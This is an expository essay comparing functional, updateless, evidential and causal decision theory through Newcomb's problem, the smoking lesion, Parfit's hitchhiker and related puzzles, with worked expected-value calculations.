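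*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, summarises FDT as choosing the output that has the best effects "across all instances" of the agent's algorithm. A writer can easily slip from saying that an agent controls its algorithm's output to saying that it controls the algorithm. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT in terms of outputs, and one draft likewise says that agents control the output of their algorithm. Another draft uses the phrase "control over your algorithm". Both drafts explain the claim by saying that the agent is free to cooperate or defect, so the two wordings presumably mean the same thing. But someone who had read only the second could reasonably ask how an agent picks its algorithm.

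It is also unclear what "the agent" refers to. In *Notes on can you control the past*, a speaker describes himself as a longer calculation than "The Algorithm", which he follows and which the predictor examined. He thinks the algorithm controlled the past and he did not, but he adds that he can't choose anything other than what the algorithm selects. He distinguishes a whole person from the part of him that decides, and neither chooses a program.

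The other copies needn't run exactly the same code. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the example of two chess programs with different code that always pick the same move. FDT can treat them as instances of one function, while the program submitted in Tennenholtz's game would treat them as different programs.

### The agent settles a whole policy

Wei Dai set out what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post from 2009. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code and an input X that contains all its memories and observations. S has to produce an output Y, and Dai remarks that "Run S" doesn't explain how it should do so, because the question is what S should be.

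Here he takes up the designer's question, but the theory that follows has S compare outputs. S regards the world as a program that calls S somewhere inside it. If S gives a certain output for X, every part of the world that calls S with X receives that output. Programs that don't call S may also be affected, if they contain another program that always gives the same answers. S may be unsure which program the world is, so it considers a list of them. For each possible output, it asks how those programs would run, and it picks

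Y\* = argmax_Y Σ_E P_Y(E) · U(E)

E is a set of execution histories, one for each program on the list, and each history records everything that happens when its program runs. P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs would run this way if S output Y on input X. U(E) is how much S values that result. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities, and he says that how it should work is an open problem.

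In the formula, S never updates on X by ruling out worlds that don't fit it. Dai uses an urn example to show that S can still behave as if it had updated. The urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one by one without being put back. Before each draw, S gives the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher for more accurate probabilities. The best rule for S is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives 1/2 for the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updates would give the same probabilities. When S considers its output for the history "one red ball", it can ignore the runs that began with a white ball, because those runs never call S with that history and so their scores don't depend on that output.

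UDT can't ignore the other runs when they involve a predictor. In Dai's *counterfactual mugging*, S starts with $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, S must decide whether to give the $100 away. If it lands tails, a predictor pays S $10,000 if she forecasts that S would have given the money away after heads. With a perfect predictor, giving leaves S with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves S with $100 either way. UDT therefore gives the money away, even after S has seen the coin land heads. With an imperfect predictor, UDT gives the money away if doing so raises the probability of the favourable forecast by more than one percentage point.

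This first version of UDT evaluates outputs as if it had not yet observed anything, but it chooses only one output at a time. Dai found a problem with this and corrected it in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. In his example, someone copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each must pick A or B without communicating. They get $10 each if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same.

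Copy 1 asks what would follow if S gave the output A for the input "1". The answer depends on what S outputs for the input "2", and the supposition doesn't settle that. If copy 1 assumes its twin will do the same, both options look worth nothing. If it assumes its twin will do the opposite, both look worth $10. Either way the options are tied, and if S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies pick A and get nothing.

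In the corrected version, S ranks complete mappings from inputs to outputs, which are policies, and then looks up the output for the input it actually received:

f\* = argmax_f Σ_E P_f(E) · U(E), and S returns f\*(X)

Two of the four mappings in the example give both copies the same letter and are worth nothing. The other two are worth $10 to each copy. S still has to break a tie, but this time both copies rank the same four mappings with the same code, so they break it the same way. If they choose "A for 1, B for 2", each copy follows its part and both get $10.

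Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that also ranges over policies, which matters in some problems with several agents, but they use the simpler rule in their paper.

Choosing a policy is closer to choosing a program than choosing a single output is, because a policy settles what the agent would do in every situation. A commenter on Dai's post brought the two even closer by proposing that S imagine its creator had enough time and computing power to write a giant table of the best output for every input, and then return the table's entry for X. Another commenter nicknamed this "pass the buck" decision theory. The agent would do what a designer would have wanted, but it would still be using the code it already had.

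### Who chose the code that does the choosing?

A commenter on Casper's post saw two difficulties with taking the choice of code literally. First, if agents can choose their code, then CDT and EDT agents should be able to choose code that does well in Newcomb's problem, and it is unclear what FDT adds. Second, if an agent uses its current code to choose its next code, then it must have used earlier code to choose the current code, and so on without end.

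The first difficulty is a fair objection to the designer's reading, since designers who follow different theories may well install the same program. But the case of the robot that rewrote itself at noon shows that the theories can still conflict once a forecast has been made.

The history of an agent's code needn't be an infinite regress. A robot's code may come from a programmer, and her way of thinking may come from her upbringing and genes, but the chain begins somewhere with something no agent chose. So if an agent could choose an act only by first choosing the code that produced it, no agent would ever have chosen anything.

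One commenter in the thread replied that an agent settles how its code behaves, while the code itself stays the same. In this framing, the commenter added, the agent is the source code. This stops the regress, because the agent can act without first selecting a program.

The question about the two source codes in the desert was a response to this. It received a more technical answer, which drew on a method computer scientists use to give programs a precise meaning. The method starts with a blank description of what a program does and uses the program to fill it in. Here is a toy program with three rules.

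1. If it owes a friend $5, it pays.
2. If it owes a driver $1,000, it does whatever it does when it owes a friend $5.
3. If a driver asks whether it would pay, it answers truthfully.

On each pass, the rules use only what earlier passes have established.

| | Owes a friend $5 | Owes a driver $1,000 | Driver asks whether it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ? | ? | ? |
| After pass 1 | pays | ? | ? |
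| After pass 2 | pays | pays | ? |
| After pass 3 | pays | pays | "yes" |
| After pass 4 | pays | pays | "yes" |

The fourth pass adds nothing, so the description is a *fixed point* of the rules, meaning that applying them again doesn't change it. It is the *least* fixed point because it contains only what the rules establish from a blank start. "Least" would matter if the second rule were instead "if it owes a driver $1,000, it does whatever it does when it owes a driver $1,000". Then "pays" and "doesn't pay" would both be consistent with the rules, but the least fixed point would leave the entry blank, and a computer running the program would loop forever. An agent therefore can't settle what it does merely by finding a consistent description of itself.

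According to the answer in the thread, an agent decides which fully worked-out description its code ends up with. Everything else that happens is a consequence, because predictors and copies depend on that description. On this account, a fixed program can still have something to decide because the entry for the driver is blank until the program works it out.

But the toy program doesn't compare any options. A program that chooses would fill in at least some of its blanks by comparing the results of different entries, and it needs a rule for comparing them. It could use the rule of EDT, CDT or FDT, and in each case its behaviour would have a least fixed point. The reply identifies what a program determines, and an EDT agent could accept all of it.

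In the other reply, a commenter wrote that you can choose your source code in this sense: "If you pick A, your source code will have been such that you picked ..." The same goes for B. Here the agent picks an act rather than installing code, and the act shows what its code must have been like all along.

This is almost exactly how an EDT agent reasons about its code. In the earlier example of programs G and K, giving the money away was evidence that the agent ran G, but didn't cause it to run G. In a further comment in the thread, someone noted the resemblance and said that choosing is always like this for a compatibilist about free will, and that EDT has no trouble with compatibilism.

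A CDT agent can agree that its act will reveal what its code was, since this is true whatever theory the agent follows. The theories disagree about how much this should count when the agent ranks its acts. The reply doesn't settle that, so it can't distinguish the source-code account from EDT. It could distinguish them if it were a claim about what agents should suppose when they consider acting otherwise, as in the view called policy-dependent source code.

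### Searching through other decision functions

Yudkowsky and Soares consider another way to make the choice of code part of the decision. In a variant they call FDT′, the agent goes through a list of other decision functions, works out how well it would do with each, and imitates the best one, instead of asking what would happen if its own decision function gave a different output. This is attractive because if the list includes a function that always cooperates, the agent can work out what that function does without supposing anything impossible.

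But the agent is running d, the function that goes through the list, and d is not on the list. In the twin game, the twin also runs d. Suppose the agent imagines running "always cooperate" while its twin continues to run d. The twin then has some fixed probability p of cooperating, so the agent expects 2p from "always cooperate" and 2p + 1 from "always defect". It therefore imitates "always defect". Its twin has gone through the same list and does the same, so they get 1 each. The agent was trying to avoid an impossible supposition, but it ended up reasoning like a CDT agent.

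To reach the better answer, the agent would have to imagine that its twin's function changed along with its own. It would have to imagine a similar change in a predictor's model, since the predictor has modelled d and has no reason to model whichever function the agent is considering. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, say that the agent must imagine a world where all predictors of d predict "as if d behaved like" the function under consideration. But that means supposing that d behaves differently from how it does, which is the kind of supposition FDT′ was meant to avoid.

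The code in *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* gets the right answer in the twin game because its environment runs each candidate policy for both players. This setup is correct if a designer will give both players the winning policy. If the players run the search themselves, the line that computes the twin's move should call the search instead of the candidate. The search would then call the environment, which would call the search again, and neither would ever finish. The designer avoids this loop because neither player runs the procedure she uses to choose their code.

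## Why do both accounts take one box, and why do they split over the smoking lesion?

An agent following EDT and an agent following FDT do the same sums in Newcomb's problem. Each expects the opaque box to be full with 99% probability if she takes only that box, and with 1% probability if she takes both. So

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

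In one place, Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the expected value of taking one box under EDT, but this is a misprint. With their predictor's 99% accuracy, the value is $990,000, the figure they print for FDT.

As in the twin game, an agent following CDT uses one fixed probability whichever act she considers, here the probability p that the box is full. She gets

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

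Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever p is.

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT and FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if the box is 1% likely to be full | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if it is 50% likely to be full | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| CDT, if it is 99% likely to be full | $990,000 | $991,000 |

A CDT agent who knows how she reasons will also expect the predictor to have foreseen her choice, so her p should be about 1%. She then agrees with the others that taking both boxes is worth $11,000, and disagrees only about what taking one box would have been worth.

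The predictor doesn't need to be nearly as good as 99%. If she is right with probability q about each act, EDT and FDT favour one box when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which means q has to be above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 50.05%, the box is full 50.05% of the time for people who take one box and 49.95% of the time for people who take both. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point, multiplied by a million dollars, is exactly worth the thousand dollars in the clear box.

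### Why the two agents leave the $1,000 behind

Eve, the EDT agent, takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box is full. She doesn't need to know why her act and the box's contents are correlated, because the reason doesn't affect her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. She treats the forecast, like a twin's act, as another result of the function that produces her own act. So when she supposes that the function outputs "both boxes", she supposes that the forecast changes too.

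Fiona can work out that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that the box is full. She still doesn't take the extra $1,000, because her confidence rests on her function outputting "one box". If she supposes a different output, she has to give up that confidence too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare keeping it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

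Defenders of taking both boxes often appeal to *dominance*, the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if another would be better however the world turns out. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking the one. But the principle leads to bad choices if the state of the world depends on the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. Whether she passes or fails, she'll have more fun if she doesn't study, but that is a reason to skip studying only if studying makes no difference to whether she passes.

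The chapter distinguishes three ways a state and an act can be independent. They are logically independent if every combination of them is possible, causally independent if neither influences the other, and probabilistically independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of Eve's act. A CDT agent takes causal independence to be enough for dominance, but an EDT agent doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT has its own version of dominance, which holds fixed the link between the function and the forecast. They say that taking both boxes is the worse act by that standard. None of these theories recommends an act that is dominated in its own sense, so dominance can't settle which theory is right.

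### Renaming the boxes

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980) described the *smoking lesion* problem. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. An agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should she smoke?

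Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) with seeing that an agent's probabilities for Newcomb's problem can be reused here with the names changed.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Take only the opaque box | Refrain |
| Predisposed to take both boxes | Has the lesion |
| Predisposed to take one box | Has no lesion |
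| Predictor forecasts "both boxes" | Gets cancer |
| Opaque box is full | Survives |

The EDT formula contains only probabilities and utilities, and renaming changes neither. Refraining is worth $990,000, smoking is worth $11,000, and Eve refrains.

These figures assume that all smokers have the lesion and nobody else does, but Eve would give up smoking even if the correlation were much weaker. Having the lesion lowers the chance of survival by 98 percentage points, so it would only need to be just over 0.1 percentage points more common among smokers than among other people.

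A CDT agent can also reuse her calculation. Smoking doesn't affect her chance of cancer, so it is worth an extra $1,000 whatever that chance is, and she smokes.

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke. In both problems, something the agent can't influence has already determined whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Defenders of CDT argue from this parallel that since refraining from smoking is plainly irrational, taking one box must be irrational too, and Newcomb's predictor simply rewards people for an irrational choice.

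Like the robot that rewrites itself at noon, a CDT agent should bind herself to take one box if she can do so before the predictor examines her. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she should turn down a similar commitment not to smoke, even if it took effect before the cancer spread, because it would cost her $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer. So even CDT treats the two problems differently if the agent can act early enough. This shows that the analogy between them is incomplete, though it doesn't prove that taking one box is rational once the predictor has left.

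### Why Fiona smokes

In Fiona's diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of her decision function to both her act and the forecast. In her diagram of the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from that output to her act but none runs to the cancer, because the cancer doesn't depend on how she decides.

To work out her choice in full, Yudkowsky and Soares have to say how the lesion produces smokers. In their model it works through taste. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and people without it value smoking at −$1. Tastes are among the inputs to a decision, so Fiona could be running either of two decision functions, one for each taste, and she doesn't know which. Suppose that she has the taste for smoking, that she thinks the lesion 50% likely, and that she expects someone without the taste to refrain. Her calculation for the function she is in fact running is

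smoke: 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500

refrain: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

The probability of the lesion is 50% in both lines. Smoking adds $1,000 only in the half of cases where this function controls what she does, so it is worth $500 more on average, and she smokes.

A lesion can't change what a fixed function outputs for a fixed input, so it has to work by changing the inputs, as here, or by overriding the output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses overriding to analyse a problem from Joyce called Murder Lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit.

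Out of 100 people, 16 with the lesion and 8 without it shoot, so two thirds of those who shoot miss. Shooting therefore has an expected utility of about −16.7 according to EDT, and an EDT agent with no further information about herself doesn't shoot.

In the FDT analysis, some people are wired to shoot or to hold back regardless of what their decision function outputs. The lesion affects which wiring they are likely to have, but not how often the wiring overrides the function. So when the function does decide, one person in five has the lesion, as in the whole population. Shooting then has an expected utility of 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and an FDT agent shoots. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that people who shoot may end up worse off on average, but attributes this to factors that the function doesn't control. It also allows that the answer could be different if the story were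 filled in another way.

### The tickle defence

Does EDT really tell people not to smoke? People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a first-class ticket doesn't make them richer. *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on a chapter of Ahmed's book, points out that no existing decision theory recommends flying first class as a way to become rich. EDT doesn't recommend it because the agent already knows how much money she has, so buying the ticket would tell her nothing new about it.

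The philosopher Ellery Eells (1984) defended EDT in a similar way. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", then an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. Suppose a population of 200 people divides as follows.

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, lesion | 72 | 18 |
| Craving, no lesion | 8 | 2 |
| No craving, lesion | 1 | 9 |
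| No craving, no lesion | 9 | 81 |

Overall, 73 of the 90 smokers (81%) have the lesion, compared with 27 of the 110 people who refrain (25%). An agent who knows only these totals would value smoking at about $196,000 and refraining at about $749,000, so under EDT she refrains. But among people with the craving, 90% have the lesion whether or not they smoke. An agent who notices that she has the craving therefore expects a 10.8% chance of survival either way. Smoking is worth $109,000 to her and refraining $108,000, so she smokes.

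The defence works only if the agent can observe whatever the lesion does to her decision. Ahmed calls this the assumption that the inputs to her deliberation are transparent to her. If the lesion had another influence she couldn't detect, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion after she had taken the craving into account.

The tickle defence can also affect what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor measures only how strongly people are drawn to the clear box. Someone who can feel the strength of that pull already has all the evidence the predictor had, so her act tells her nothing more about the forecast, and EDT recommends both boxes. But if the predictor is still 99% accurate among people who all feel the same pull, the act remains evidence and EDT recommends one box. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the tickle defence and Jeffrey's related procedure, ratification,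 can yield a version of EDT that recommends smoking but also taking both boxes. They describe both procedures as ways of constructing the agent's beliefs so that her probability of taking one box is zero, and an agent following EDT never considers acts with probability zero. A defender of EDT who wants to smoke and also collect the million has to show that self-knowledge removes the correlation with the lesion but not the correlation with the forecast.

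Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that the smoking lesion is contrived, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. They think it is even more unfair to EDT than people generally suppose. If Eve lives among people who reason as she does, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently, and not know it. They conclude that the problem is "badly confused", say they include it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves it out and tests EDT with a blackmail problem in which the agent can know herself perfectly.

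So the smoking lesion is weak evidence against EDT, and more useful for showing how EDT and FDT differ. An EDT agent ignores a correlation between her act and the world only if something else she knows already accounts for it. An FDT agent can also ignore a correlation because of where it comes from.

### Which correlations survive a change of code?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function. They give the example of a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. If the calculator had displayed a different number, she would have written that one instead, so her notes depend on its output. Now suppose that her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither calculator's colour depends on the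 other's.

Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most predictors wouldn't need a model of the agent's decision function. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. She might instead know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the clear box green because she knows that green is the agent's favourite colour. If FDT treats all of these as mere correlations, FDT agents will take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill considers accepting this result, as Abram Demski had suggested to him, but thinks that doing so would remove much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts.

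Casper agrees that a predictor doesn't need to know an agent's decision process, but he thinks some correlations between prediction and choice should count and others shouldn't. In his example, 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A designer choosing an agent's code can then compare the results directly.

| | Agent has brown eyes | Agent has blue eyes |
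|---|---|---|
| Code that takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Code that takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Code that takes both boxes does better whatever the agent's eye colour. *Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the same conclusion about a blue-eyed FDT agent whose predictor looks only at her eyes.

Casper turns this into a test. In his sense, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on "correlations that cannot be confounded by my choice of what source code A runs", where A is the agent. A correlation counts if it would survive a change of code. If a designer gives a brown-eyed agent code that takes both boxes, the predictor will still forecast one box, so the correlation breaks and doesn't count. If the predictor instead runs the agent's code, changing the code also changes the forecast, and the correlation survives. The lesion fails the test because rewriting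 a smoker's code to make her refrain would leave the lesion in place.

Nationality fails it too, at least as MacAskill describes the case, since new code wouldn't change where the agent comes from. A reply to MacAskill points out that Scots may behave alike for a reason. If one Scot in ten takes both boxes because of a fairy tale they all heard as children, an agent who is one of them might reasonably suppose that if she decided differently, the others would too. Their choices would then depend partly on something they share with her. But this would matter only if a change in their behaviour were enough to shift the forecast.

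MacAskill's example also doesn't separate FDT from EDT as clearly as it seems to, because most people know their nationality and eye colour. If Eve knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor looked at nothing else, she already knows that the box is probably full, and her act gives no further evidence. She takes both boxes, just as Fiona does. Eve and Fiona would differ if the predictor looked only at eye colour and Eve didn't know hers. If half the population had brown eyes, taking one box would make it 99% likely that hers were brown. She would again calculate $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and take one, while a designer would still write code that takes both.

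Predictions based on past behaviour are harder to classify. Casper considers a predictor who watches an agent in other Newcomb-like situations and infers something about its code. He says that this falls outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the predictor doesn't know what function the agent computes, but that it has the same effect as if she did. A commenter replied that the definition already covers this case. The agent's past acts depended on its decision procedure, so a forecast based on them also depends on that procedure, though less directly. The scribe example supports this reading, because the scribe's notes can depend on the sum without her doing any arithmetic. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats indirect predictors the same way, using the example of a character who looks up the agent's future movements in a reliable appointment book.

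But past behaviour depends on what the code did then, and the agent is deciding what to do now. Suppose a predictor watches ten practice rounds for small stakes, and fills the box in the real round if the agent took one box every time. In the real round, code that always takes both boxes will get $1,000, code that always takes one box will get $1,000,000, and code that takes one box in practice but both in the real round will get $1,001,000. Some changes to the code would change the forecast and others wouldn't, so Casper's test has no single answer unless we specify which changes are allowed. FDT similarly needs to specify whether Fiona, when she supposes that her function has a different output in the real round, should also suppose that it had different outputs in the practice rounds. She probably should if the function handles every round in the same way, but she has no obvious reason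 to if it can tell them apart. Eve's choice is easier if she remembers the practice rounds, because she already knows the forecast and takes both boxes.

MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. He imagines a physical process that makes people tend to take one box and also puts money in that box. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. In a second case, the process leaves the box alone, and a person looks at the process and fills the box for people it will cause to take only one. FDT would apparently switch to recommending one box, although the only difference is that the process's influence on the box now passes through a person.

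Casper's test gives a better answer because it doesn't depend on whether anybody is watching. Changing the agent's code changes both the process and the money if the process is the running of that code, but if the process is separate, the money stays where it is in both versions. MacAskill's other version of the objection, in which the process is gradually made more like a predictor until one tiny physical change switches FDT's advice, is harder to answer. EDT also has a threshold, at 50.05%, but an agent close to it loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. FDT's defenders could give the same reply if dependence came in degrees. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that FDT needs an account of similarity between functions and that nobody has a full one.

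It may sometimes be unclear whether two systems are running the same function. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and none wherever the ordinary one shows a minus sign. The calculators compute different functions if the minus sign means "negative" abroad, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". He thinks only our interpretation settles which is right, so whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm would also be a matter of interpretation. Casper's test partly avoids this problem, since whether new code would have led to a different forecast doesn't depend on how anyone reads the symbols. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, from July 2026, sketches another version of FDT designed to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz raise.

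Casper's test, however, excludes some cases that Yudkowsky and Soares want to include. They imagine two species on opposite sides of the universe that independently arrive at the same decision theory. The behaviour of each would depend on the same function, although neither species affected the other. Changing one agent's code would do nothing to anyone on the other planet, so the correlation breaks under Casper's test. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the result of the test depends on when someone chooses the code. The correlation survives if a programmer writes the code before the copying but breaks if she edits one player afterwards.

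## Pay or don't pay after being picked up in the desert?

When the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker chooses, she already knows what the predictor did, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem. This is enough for EDT and FDT to recommend different choices, even if Eve and Fiona agree about every probability and dollar amount in the story.

### The choice at the cash machine

By the time Eve reaches the cash machine, her observation x includes the fact that she has arrived. The EDT formula conditions on x for both acts, so the outcome in which the driver leaves her behind has probability zero either way. That leaves

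pay: 1 × −$1,000 = −$1,000

refuse: 1 × $0 = $0

and she refuses. The driver's 99% accuracy has dropped out of the calculation. Refusing is still strong evidence that the driver misread her, but the mistake was in her favour and she has already had the benefit. A CDT agent gets the same two numbers, because paying now can't affect a ride that is over, and she refuses too.

The result depends on the driver being fallible. If the driver never made a mistake and Eve knew it, "arrived and refused" would have probability zero. The EDT formula skips acts with probability zero, so she would pay. If the driver made even one mistake in a million, she would refuse.

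Eve can work all this out while she is still in the desert. So she can't honestly say she will pay, and the driver leaves her there 99 times out of 100.

### The choice before the driver decides

Now compare two programs before the driver has made a forecast. They differ only in what they do at the cash machine. A program that pays gets the ride with a probability of 99%, and a program that doesn't pay gets it with a probability of 1%. So

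pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$990 − $10,000 = −$10,990

don't pay: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000

The program that pays is better by $979,010. This is the comparison that the reader in Casper's thread had in mind.

The driver can be much less accurate than this. If the driver is right with probability q about each kind of program, the values are

pay: q × −$1,000 + (1 − q) × −$1,000,000 = $999,000q − $1,000,000

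don't pay: (1 − q) × $0 + q × −$1,000,000 = −$1,000,000q

The two expected values are equal when 1,999,000q = 1,000,000, so paying is the better program if q, the driver's accuracy, is above about 0.50025.

The corresponding figure in Newcomb's problem was 50.05%. An agent who takes one box gives up $1,000 whether or not that box is full. A traveller who pays gives up $1,000 only if she gets the ride, which happens about half the time when the driver is barely better than chance. Her expected cost is about $500, so the driver's accuracy needs to exceed 50% by only about half as much as the predictor's does in Newcomb's problem.

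In the desert, Eve would accept these figures, because they are her own expected utilities before she learns whether the driver will take her. She and Fiona disagree about whether the figures still matter at the cash machine.

### Why Fiona pays a driver who has already stopped

Like Eve, Fiona knows she has reached the city, but she uses this only to identify which output she is choosing, the one for the input "in the city". When she compares her options, she still considers outcomes in which she never got there.

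In her diagram, an arrow runs from that output to the driver's forecast, because the driver is forecasting what she would do on arrival. Another runs from the forecast to whether she gets the ride. The output also controls what she does at the cash machine, but only if she reaches it.

She first supposes that her function outputs "pay" for the input "in the city". The driver probably foresees this and takes her, and she pays, so this output is worth −$10,990. She then supposes that the function outputs "refuse" instead. The driver probably foresees that too and drives off, in which case she never gets the chance to refuse. This output is worth −$990,000, which is less, so she pays.

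The second supposition is strange for someone standing in the city, since in most of the cases it covers she would still be in the desert. Fiona knows she is in the city, and she doesn't think refusing would send her back. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she treats her present reasoning as the procedure the driver has already predicted. If that procedure had reached a different conclusion, the driver would probably have predicted differently and left her in the desert, with no chance to act on that conclusion.

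Casper's test leads to the same conclusion. If a designer had given the traveller code that made her refuse to pay, the driver would probably have read that in her face, so the forecast would still be correlated with her act if her code were changed.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Gary Drescher (2006) described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. As Yudkowsky and Soares state it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Should an agent who sees both boxes full leave the $1,000?

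Eve conditions on what she sees. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so she takes both. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so Eve will usually find the second box empty.

Fiona again varies the output of her function. She also has to account for what she would do if she found the second box empty, because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

| Output on seeing a full box | If she would leave the $1,000 on seeing an empty box | If she would take the $1,000 on seeing an empty box |
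|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $10,010 | $11,000 |

Taking only the one box when Fiona sees it full is far better in both columns. The forecast is only about what she would do if she saw a full box, so she loses nothing by taking the $1,000 when the box is empty. So Fiona leaves the $1,000 if the box holds the million and takes it if the box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares say one-boxing here is equivalent to paying the driver. The amounts support this if we assume an agent who finds an empty box takes the $1,000.

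| Parfit's hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city, refuses | $0 | Box is full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Reaches the city, pays | −$1,000 | Box is full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Box is empty, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each value on the right is the value on the left plus $1,001,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which act has the higher expected utility, so EDT, CDT and FDT each give the same advice in both problems.

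Many people have different intuitions about the two problems. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because the hitchhiker story makes death in the desert vivid, while Newcomb's problem draws attention to the visible $1,000. Refusing to pay also means cheating someone who saved your life.

Gratitude and promises complicate the example. Under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post on the hitchhiker, a commenter argued that a rescued person pays because breaking a promise is bad for her in itself. Ordinary decision theory can handle this, because if breaking her word were as bad for Eve as losing $1,500, she would lose less by paying than by refusing, and so she would pay. This may well be true of most real travellers, but it changes the utilities that the problem specifies. It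 also doesn't apply to the post's version, where the rescuer never speaks to the traveller, so she has made no promise. Following Drescher, the post instead treats paying as a means to an end that it doesn't cause.

In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith suggests removing the moral element by replacing the driver with a mean, non-conscious AI system. The system demands that the traveller burn the money and destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine. Anyone who would still burn the money has a reason other than gratitude.

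### What Eve can do while she is still in the desert

In the desert, Eve would like to be someone who pays. She can't become one just by deciding to pay later because, as Parfit pointed out, she knows that she won't. She needs to do something now that will change either what she does in the city or what she knows when she does it.

Eve could commit herself to paying. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agent who puts $1,001 in escrow with a third party, who returns it only if she takes one box. Suppose Eve can make a similar arrangement by phone before the driver decides, and gets her $1,001 back only if she pays the fare. At the cash machine, paying then costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,001, so she pays. Because the driver can see this in advance, she probably gets the ride.

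The post's author was unsure whether EDT recommends the deposit. If an agent ignores how she will choose later, she sees no advantage in it, because someone who takes one box gets the million with or without a deposit, so even a small fee would put her off. But if she thinks ahead, she realises that she will take both boxes without a deposit and one box with it. With the perfect predictor in the post, that is a choice between $1,000 and $1,000,000. The doubt seems unnecessary for an agent who knows how she chooses, because EDT values the deposit by everything it is evidence for, including her own later act.

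Eve could also rewrite her code so that it pays on arrival. The CDT robot in the earlier example had to rewrite itself before the predictor examined it, but Eve only has to act before she finds out what the driver decided. Until then, binding herself to pay or rewriting her code is still evidence that the driver predicted she would pay.

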